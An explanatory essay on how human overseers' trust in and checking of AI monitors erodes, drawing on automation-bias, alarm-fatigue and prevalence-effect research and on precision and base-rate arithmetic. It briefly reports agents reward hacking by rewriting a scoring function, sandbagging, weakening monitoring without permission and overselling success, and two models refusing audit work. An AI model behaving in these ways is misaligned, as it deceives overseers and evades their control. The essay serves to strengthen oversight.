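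With language models, the next task may also be quite unlike the one a person has seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how far people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

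For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They generalised when the questions seemed related, so the researchers had to search for such pairs to get enough data. A model trained on the survey predicted that a person would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. These figures don't measure the size of the revisions.

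This counts against the simplest version of the single-check hypothesis, in which any success produces general trust. Much depends on whether overseers see a monitor's verdicts as one task or many. A correct flag on a data theft might increase their trust only in flags on data theft, or it might increase their trust in everything the monitor does, including its clearances, even though the flag is almost no evidence about those. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 experiment, suggests the broader effect. It found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

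Vafa and colleagues also found that generalising from one answer can be least reliable where mistakes are serious. They measured how well people's predicted expectations matched the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 scored best when they treated misplaced trust and misplaced doubt as equally bad. It scored worst, though only narrowly (0.379, against 0.392 for the best), when they penalised misplaced trust heavily, as for a user who wants to be 99% sure. All eight models are now long out of date, but the survey results describe people, whose habits may have changed more slowly.

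People tend to assume that tasks that are hard for a person are also hard for an AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people used performance on one task to predict performance on another. They predicted well for humans but poorly for language models. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that trust fell sharply when an AI gave answers unlike those a person would give, even when they were no less informative than other unhelpful answers. In its laboratory experiments, people treated an AI's failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones as strong evidence about its overall ability.

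A newer paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people rely less on an AI tool after it fails at easy tasks than after it fails at hard ones. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten diagrams that the tool had drawn on request, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids slightly more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

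More errors did lower the bids, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. A person who expected the tool to keep the same success rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, participants undervalued the tool most after one error, and their bids fell by 6 cents while its value fell by 20. Dislike of risk, or doubts about writing their own prompts, could explain some of this. The pattern also fits the finding of Benjamin and colleagues that people give too little weight to larger samples. The experiment had no group that saw ten successes, so it cannot show how much the first error lowered bids.

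*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports the experiments closest to auditing a monitor. Participants acted as safety auditors of an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. In the first of three experiments, 33 people rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 on 48 image sequences. Across all three, the ratings depended partly on how many images had a mistake, how many people were present, and how plausible the mistake was, such as whether the AI had missed someone hard to see or someone in plain sight.

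How close people were to the tracks influenced the ratings most, although the instructions had said that the AI could not assess danger. Overseers might similarly lose more trust in a monitor that misses one serious sabotage attempt than in one that misses ten trivial rule violations, even though the ten misses are better evidence of its recall. There is good reason to fix a serious miss quickly, but its severity is poor evidence of how often the monitor misses things.

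### First impressions and the ability to spot an error

The order in which people see successes and errors can also matter. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which 111 people reviewed the same 40 insect photographs, with labels they believed came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. One group saw all the correct labels first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. About half the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about insects.

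Among participants with training, those who saw the errors first reported much lower trust on average, and their trust stayed low after the classifier began to get everything right. Only 8 of the 27 said their trust had risen. One had noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes "were too scandalous". Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, but they still overestimated the classifier's accuracy at the end.

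This seems to conflict with the button-pressing experiment, where the latest cases counted most. Perhaps that is because the students were only learning odds, whereas the entomologists had formed an opinion of the classifier and were reluctant to give it up. Still, people lost a good first impression more easily than they got over a bad one. Real monitors are also right far more often than this classifier, so few overseers will start with a long run of errors. They are much more likely to see a run of early successes, and the trained participants did revise their trust after one.

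The untrained participants trusted the classifier too much whichever order they saw. Nourani and colleagues argue that these participants could not recognise the errors, so seeing a wrong label did little to lower their trust. Overseers are in the same position when they lack the knowledge or time to judge a transcript properly. The coding overseers in *Looks Fine to Me*, whose tests did not expose the hidden defect, would have counted many faulty results as successes.

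### From the laboratory to the overseer's desk

None of these experiments varied how many of an AI monitor's verdicts overseers had verified and then measured how many later cases they opened. Müller varied the mistakes a detector made and the number of people it had to find, but measured ratings. Anthis and colleagues varied the number of errors in a fixed set of ten cases, but their AI tool drew diagrams. The claim that one good spot check produces deference is therefore an extrapolation from button presses, exam questions and insect photographs to long transcripts, and from students and online volunteers to professional overseers.

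The argument also infers behaviour from trust, whereas most of the experiments on AI asked people what they believed or how they rated a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust and reliance have no simple relationship, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a design that could help, recording users' trust after each problem and comparing it with whether they accept the AI's next recommendation.

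Overseers also may not know whether the monitor was right. In experiments that use insect labels or exam questions, the experimenter knows the correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that research on calibrated trust assumes someone can always tell whether the AI was correct, and that it mostly studies isolated recommendations. An overseer reading about a deleted database may be unable to tell whether anyone had authorised the deletion. If overseers resolve such doubts in the monitor's favour, they will record a success they never verified, and it may raise their trust as much as a real one.

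## What happens to checking once a system has seemed reliable?

Since the early 1990s, psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators have directly measured whether people still catch a machine's mistakes, which ratings of trust cannot show. They usually let an automated aid work well for a while, then make it fail and count how many people notice.

### Failures that people stop watching for

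*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people miss more failures once they have grown used to a machine. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

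Participants monitoring an automated routine whose reliability varied caught 82% of its failures, while those monitoring one whose reliability was constant caught 33%. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people stop watching a machine once they think they know what to expect from it, good or bad.

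When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) later made the automation fail only once. When participants were doing several tasks, about half caught that failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed. They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. An overseer who reads transcripts between other duties is therefore more at risk than one who does nothing else. (Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that checking a reliable machine less can be the best use of an operator's time, in which case a missed failure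 alone does not prove complacency.)

Among older studies, the closest parallel to an AI monitor's misses comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) looked at cancers that the software had left unmarked. Readers without the software recognised 46% of them, but readers with it recognised only 21%, so the second group missed more than half of the cancers they would probably have found unaided. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign of health, and an overseer who opens a cleared transcript could easily take the clearance as a sign that nothing is wrong.

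### Following advice that is wrong

People make an omission error when they fail to act because an automated aid gave no warning, and a commission error when they follow an aid's wrong advice. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots on simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make both errors.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured commission errors in a setting where the right answer was always available. After several hours of training and a test, 56 engineering students in Berlin ran the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Forty-two of them had an automated aid that named the fault when something broke, and they could check its diagnosis by opening a few instrument readings. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis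 before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Until then, students who used it had diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91% for those working alone. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students who had worked without an aid throughout diagnosed the same fault correctly. In two earlier studies by the same research group, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

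Wrong advice seems to do more damage than missing advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) used a similar simulation in which the aid worked perfectly for several trials and then gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. When the aid gave no diagnosis, people took longer and were only somewhat less accurate.

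When an AI monitor misses something, the overseer also gets no advice, but this is harder to notice. People who are used to getting a diagnosis will notice when none arrives. In the example week, the monitor flags 200 of 100,000 transcripts, so an overseer expects no flag on 99.8% of them and has no reason to be surprised by another unflagged transcript.

### Looking without seeing

Skipped checks explain only part of the Berlin results. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped some of the necessary readings, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

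Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, and five of these had looked at all the necessary readings. Four of the five could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three said the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one had noticed the contradiction, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study also tended to remember cues they had expected but that had not been there.

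This makes it harder to measure deference by counting the cases that overseers open. A log of opened readings would not have revealed any problem with these students, and a log of opened transcripts can't show whether anyone read them attentively. Distinguishing attentive reading from merely opening a transcript requires cases with known errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers worked on 71 tasks in which an AI agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. They did some checking of their own in 65 of these tasks, but in only 35 did that checking produce evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 5 of those 35 they misread the evidence. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

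### How a good record can sustain itself

Manzey and colleagues proposed that two feedback loops govern how much people check. In the first, each correct result raises trust, so people check less, and if nothing bad follows, they check even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust and people check more. The second loop is stronger, but it works only if someone notices the failure, and reduced checking makes that less likely. A monitor's record can therefore keep looking good because nobody is testing the monitor.

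Suppose an overseer verifies a share c of a monitor's verdicts, and a share e of its verdicts are wrong. The overseer will then find errors in a share c × e of all verdicts. If they assume all the unverified verdicts are correct, they will mistake c × e for the monitor's real error rate.

In the example week, the monitor flags 200 transcripts and a quarter of the flags are false alarms. Suppose the overseer verifies all the flags in the first week, and from then on verifies a share equal to twice the previous week's apparent error rate. On average, this is what happens:

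| Week | Flags verified | False alarms found | Apparent error rate | Real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 50 | 12.5 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 4 | 25 | 6.3 | 3.1% | 25% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 1.6% | 25% |

By the fifth week the monitor appears to be right more than 98% of the time, although it has not improved. The overseer should have divided the errors they found by the number of flags they verified. A quarter of those flags were wrong every week, so the estimated error rate would have stayed at about 25%. This method helps less with clearances, because an overseer who reads 50 random cleared transcripts a week would find a miss only about once in 40 weeks and would see no errors until then.

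Checking can also decline without any change in what people believe. When people skip a precaution and come to no harm, the effort they saved rewards them for skipping it, so they do it again. Psychologists call the resulting habit "learned carelessness".

The rewards favor skipping checks. Skipping one saves the same amount of time that day whether the verdict is right or wrong, and any harm from a wrong verdict may come months later or never be traced to it. Checking takes time and has a visible benefit only when the verdict is wrong, which is the case for about one in 2,000 of the example monitor's clearances.

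Some people are aware that they check less once a system has seemed reliable. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, conducted before its experiment. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others mentioned time pressure and low stakes, which can reduce checking even when the AI has no track record.

People may also switch to an easier check instead of stopping altogether. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who make this switch still feel that they are checking, and the easier check will usually find no problems, which adds to the system's record of seeming reliable. For an AI monitor, the equivalent is reading the monitor's summary of a transcript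 instead of the transcript itself.

### Does more trust really lead to less checking?

The first half of the loop, in which a good record raises trust, has fairly good support, but the evidence that higher trust then reduces checking is weak. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, some students worked through 20 correct diagnoses in a row. Their trust rose over most of the session, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly. In the first experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but the ones they dropped were useful extras. They still opened about 93% of the necessary readings, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than giving up on checking.

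Students checked slightly less thoroughly when checking took more work. They opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults. For the most complex faults, where they also had to adjust the system and watch the effect, they completed 91% of the necessary steps. Investigating a long transcript is much more work than opening two readings, so overseers may skip more checks than these students did.

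Slides published by the National Academies, citing 2021 work by Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, also report that how much people say they trust automation is positively, but often weakly, correlated with how much they depend on it. People may use automation they distrust because their employer requires it, or ignore automation they trust because they enjoy doing the task themselves.

Competition for attention explains some of the results without reference to trust. It fits the findings that people caught nearly every failure when they had nothing else to do, and that some students opened the right readings but took nothing in. If attention is the main problem, telling overseers to be more sceptical will probably achieve little. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and the Berlin students had received both.

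### The first failure and the ones after it

Many researchers expect a first-failure effect, in which people handle a system's first failure worse than later ones. The second Berlin experiment tested this by having the aid fail at the start for half of the students. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the aid failed, which was the first failure for the other half.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
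|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail. Seeing one failure seems to have protected people, which is why some researchers want to build failures into training. But the result rests on only 11 errors, so a few more or fewer could have changed it considerably.

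The early failure affected behaviour for longer than it affected trust. According to Manzey and colleagues, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the trust lost in one failure. That is close to the 19 to 1 ratio reasonable for someone who expects a system to be right 95% of the time, although a trust rating is not a probability. Yet as their trust recovered, the students who had seen the failure still opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not.

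*Looks Fine to Me* found no such lasting effect. Programmers in the study worked through two rounds of tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a hidden defect in another and visibly failed its tests in a third. The programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

Timing may have mattered, though. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of one success. At face value, it supports the single-check hypothesis, since a single good result appears to have eliminated the extra vigilance.

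The second figure comes from only six people and is far below the 39% that programmers managed before the visible failure, so the one success would have had to make them much less careful than they were at the start. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was, but they still describe it as suggestive. Chance probably accounts for some of it, since one correct answer seems unlikely to have such a large effect.

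The two studies' results may differ because the Berlin students had learned exactly which readings to open, while the programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. The students needed only a reason to look, but a programmer could be suspicious and still not know which test to write. Overseers of AI monitors are usually in a position closer to that of the programmers.

Learning which of their solutions were correct may have helped the programmers more than seeing the agent fail. The researchers gave them this feedback after the first round, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Practice could explain part of the improvement. Feedback may explain the rest by showing people errors that their own checking had missed, which is the information the loop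 takes away.

None of these experiments compares people who have confirmed no verdicts with people who have confirmed one. The Berlin students had seen at least five correct diagnoses, plus several practice trials in which the aid was always right. If checking falls sharply after the first success, it would have fallen before the researchers began to measure. The experiment can roughly rule out a strong increase in deference between the fifth success and the twentieth. The students with no earlier failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

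### Trials with AI advice

More recent studies replace the older aids with AI, or with what participants believe is AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

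Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated only 46% of those cases correctly, compared with 82% when it was right. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much of this deference, if any, came from the good start.

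Studies with other clinicians find the same basic pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than no advice did. The review adds that people are more likely to defer when an AI's output is harder to verify, which fits the Berlin results for complex faults.

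Automation bias also occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases alongside a language model's risk estimates. The more senior residents' odds of showing automation bias were less than a tenth of the junior residents' odds. With so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller.

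Language models plausibly make the bias worse, because fluent and confident writing can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. The possibility matters for AI monitors that explain their verdicts, since an overseer may judge the explanation instead of the transcript.

All these experiments use far higher error rates than an overseer would find among a working monitor's clearances. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the cases after the first ten, and the aid in the first Berlin experiment was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. The example monitor is wrong in one clearance in 2,000. It isn't clear whether real overseers would check more or less than the participants did. They may check less, because people who seldom meet errors have less reason to stay alert. But the participants knew that the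 experiment would end in a few hours and that nobody would be harmed, so real overseers might take more care.

A realistic experiment would be very slow. At one miss per 2,000 clearances, each participant would have to read about 2,000 cleared transcripts, on average, to produce one observation of whether they caught a miss. Manzey and colleagues similarly point out that these habits develop over months and years in real workplaces, while a laboratory has to reproduce them in a few hours.

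## How do false alarms and rare misconduct change the way people respond?

An overseer's trust in a monitor's flags can differ from their trust in its clearances. Joachim Meyer proposed this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. An overseer who promptly opens every flagged transcript is compliant, while one who never opens a cleared transcript relies on the monitor completely, by deferring to all its clearances.

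Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, also worked out how an ideal user would behave. Compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right (the monitor's precision), and reliance only on how often silence is right (which depends on the elusion rate). If the example monitor raised twice as many false alarms, an ideal overseer would take its flags less seriously but would have no new reason to open cleared transcripts.

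### Experiments with false alarms and misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, and these failures happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and a second had an alerting aid that was always right. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both flawed aids were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

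False alarms made the students slower to respond to real alerts. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for students who had to spot the failure unaided. Misses did not slow responses. Students whose aid missed most failures responded to its few alerts in 0.37 seconds.

The researchers measured reliance by how well students steered before any alert or failure, since a student checking the gauge is not watching the target. Students whose aid missed failures steered worse than those with a perfect aid. Students whose aid raised false alarms steered at least as badly as those whose aid missed failures, even though their aid never missed one and they could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them.

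Dixon and colleagues suggest that because false alarms are hard to overlook, they may lower people's opinion of the aid as a whole. False alarms may also be distracting, since the aid prone to them gave 72 alerts and the one that missed failures gave only 8. Results from other experiments are mixed. An earlier drone simulation, described in the same report, found a similar pattern but had too few data to establish it. In another experiment, with aids that were right between 55% and 100% of the time, false alarms mainly reduced trust in the aid's alerts and misses mainly reduced trust in its silence, though each also somewhat reduced the other kind of trust.

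The students learned about every miss, because the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had answered correctly. Those whose aid missed failures followed it on only 5% of its misses. An overseer gets no such signal about a cleared transcript, so misses can't reduce reliance on the monitor until somebody discovers them. The overseer does discover false alarms when investigating flags. An overseer's opinion of a monitor may therefore rest almost entirely on its false alarms, even if its misses do more harm.

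### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive care staff face far more false alarms than any of these students did. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco over 31 days. The bedside monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled one of six heart rhythm disturbances and found that 88.8% were false.

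A few patients caused a large share of the alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat registered only weakly in most of the electrodes' readings, accounted for 45% of the alarms the nurses checked. Another set off 211 alarms an hour for six days, mostly because nobody had adjusted the settings for a heart condition the staff already knew about. A single malfunctioning agent could fill a monitor's queue in the same way, so finding the source of false alarms is worthwhile before raising the threshold for everything.

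True alarms were often unimportant too. Leaving aside one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. They describe a 2010 death in which a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before training and 46.9% after it. The rest of the time they ignored the alarm, silenced it, switched it off without investigating or responded late. *Clinical Alarms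 in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* cautions that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue and do not agree on how to measure it.

Prescribing software records whether doctors accept or override each warning. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. Many warnings deserve to be overridden. At one hospital described in the same review, doctors received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later judged clinically insignificant, so a doctor there who overrode nine alerts in ten might have been right to do so.

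More detailed records suggest that doctors are often using judgement when they override alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall. They overrode 60% when the patient's record showed earlier use of such a drug and 4% when it didn't, presumably because a patient who had tolerated the drug before seemed likely to tolerate it again. The override rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so there is no sign that fatigue built up over the years. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60% of alerts about high blood pressure, most often because they planned to measure it again.

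Fatigue could still explain part of the overriding, and the remedy depends on its cause. People may have too much to process, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*). An overloaded overseer needs fewer flags or more time, but grouping similar flags would help more if the problem is repetition. The review of prescribing software reports that in research by Ancker and others, clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per visit, which points towards overload.

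### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore true alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. It does not appear everywhere. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers at five facilities of aircraft about to come too close together. False alerts made up 47% of the total. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them.

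Controllers had often responded before the alert sounded, because they were watching the aircraft themselves. The alert was a second source of information, and they could judge it almost at once. An overseer of AI agents usually has no source of information apart from the monitor's flags, and may need an hour to judge one. The lack of a cry-wolf effect among controllers is therefore only weak evidence that overseers will keep responding to flags after many false alarms.

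Other studies have found much higher rates of false alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts in American centres that handle aircraft between airports. The estimate depended partly on whether controllers had responded, so it can't show whether they were ignoring warnings that mattered. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace to be false. With so few real alerts, it would take many years to learn how often controllers miss one.

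### Why people miss what they rarely find

Rarity makes people worse at finding things, even without false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

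Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key, and found that the effect nearly vanished when volunteers could correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder images, resembling X-rays of luggage, people still missed rare targets when they could correct themselves. Professionals miss rare targets too. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of cancers when the test images were scattered through their normal work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half the images showed cancer.

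Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner, and they also demand stronger evidence before they say yes. The second habit can be reasonable. Suppose a transcript contains an ambiguous command that is ten times as likely in a bad transcript as in a harmless one. If three flags in four are right, the odds that this transcript is bad rise from 3 to 1 to 30 to 1, or 97%. If only one flag in 27 is right, the same command raises the probability only to 28%. A reviewer could sensibly call the transcript bad in one queue and probably harmless in the other. (A 28% chance of sabotage would still justify further investigation.)

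For overseers, the effect should be strongest when they read cleared transcripts. In the example week, one cleared transcript in 2,000 is bad, so bad transcripts are 20 times rarer than the rarest tools in Wolfe's experiment. If an overseer reads 1,000 random cleared transcripts and overlooks 30% of the bad ones, the chance of finding none rises from 61% to 70%, which makes the monitor look slightly better. Search experiments use images that take seconds to examine, so the exact figures may not apply to long transcripts. Planting bad transcripts among the cleared ones would make them less rare for the overseer.

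### How an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms

Misconduct should be much more common in flagged transcripts than in transcripts overall, but that depends on the monitor's false positive rate. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, as auditors of agent transcripts. The transcripts came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and human reviewers had labelled the misconduct in them. The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models instructed to sabotage their work.

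At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All of them caught an agent that had rewritten its scoring function so that it would always pass, and had explained the trick in its written reasoning. The auditors missed some less obvious cases. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the work.

These results are good, but when misconduct is rare, a 5% false positive rate makes most flags false alarms. In the example week, a monitor with 95% recall flags 190 of the 200 bad transcripts and 4,990 of the 99,800 harmless ones, so its precision is 3.7%. Someone reading 50 flags a week would need about two years to read all 5,180.

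The same monitor has very different precision in other places:

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Correct flags per 100,000 transcripts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1.9% | 1,805 | 4,905 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 190 | 4,990 | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Real base rates vary about this much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The model found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of a public collection of sessions and in none of Transluce's own. It found severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Some of these cases may be false alarms, although Zhang designed the model's instructions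 to avoid them. An overseer can't assume that a monitor will be as precise at their company as in a test or at another firm.

Companies that monitor agents on a large scale must already use a false positive rate much lower than 5%. On Anthropic's main internal platform, a 5% rate would mean 2.5 to 5 million false alarms a week, but the monitors flag only about 100,000 transcripts. If the monitors cover most of the traffic, their false positive rate is at most about 0.2%. The same monitor would catch no more misconduct at that rate than at 5%, and probably less, but its recall at 5% doesn't show how much less.

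Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The estimate works because an overseer who knows the error rates can correct for them. If a monitor has recall r and false positive rate f, and flags a share q of all transcripts, the base rate of misconduct is (q − f)/(r − f). In the example, q is 5.18%, so the formula gives (5.18% − 5%)/(95% − 5%) = 0.2%, which is the true rate.

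But when misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can badly distort the corrected estimate. Suppose the real false positive rate is 5.2% and the overseer believes it is 5%. The formula gives a base rate of about 0.42%, more than double the true rate. The same mistake would matter much less if 1.9% of transcripts were bad, since the estimate would be 2.1%. Auditors like these are therefore better suited to measuring common misconduct, such as everyday reward hacking, than rare sabotage.

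### Choosing between a tiring queue and a clean one

The table extends the earlier example of a lower threshold, showing how one monitor might perform at four settings in the example week:

| False positive rate | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 100 | 95 | 95% | 105 |
| 0.05% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 50 |
| 0.8% | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 20 |
| 5% | 5,180 | 190 | 3.7% | 10 |

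Raising the number of flags from 200 to 5,180 would give reviewers 40 more bad transcripts to find, but tired or inattentive reviewers would lose some of that gain. Suppose they miss 7% of the bad transcripts in the short queue, as Wolfe's volunteers did when targets were common, and 22% in the long one, which is between the volunteers' miss rates when targets appeared one time in ten and one time in a hundred. They would then find about 140 bad transcripts in the short queue and 148 in the long one. Even if they read every flag, reviewing 26 times as many would yield only about eight more cases.

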